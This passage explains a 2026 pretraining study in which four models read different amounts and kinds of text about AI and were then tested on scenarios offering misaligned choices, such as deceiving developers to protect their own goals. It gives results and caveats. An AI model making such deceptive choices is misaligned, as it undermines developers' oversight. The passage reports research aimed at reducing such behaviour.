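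Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained four models from scratch. The models had the same design but differed in what they read about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed, including text about villains such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

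The researchers then gave each model situations in which an AI could choose a good action or a tempting bad one, such as deceiving its developers to protect its own goals. Only some of these situations were similar to ones covered in the added documents.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices on questions the documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
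| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even in situations the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect only in situations the documents did cover. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time. The 45% and 51% could therefore come from models with little preference either way, and don't necessarily show that the models had learned to be villains. But random choice can't explain why the model that read very little about AI did so much better than the one that read the usual amount.

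There are other reasons for caution. The models are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the values set during training). They picked answers to written questions, so the results show what they predicted an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what they would do with real tools and a real task. The error bars reflect different prompt wordings, not repeated training runs, so some differences between models could be due to chance in training.

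The experiment also can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the researchers removed factual writing about AI along with the stories, and added news and research papers as well as film plots. The questions covered topics such as deception and seeking power, but none tested whether training on text about obliging machines makes a model better at working out what a user means.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and avoiding harm. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what self-fulfilling misalignment would predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model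 trained on a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They found that adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and that most of the benefit remained when they added the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training.
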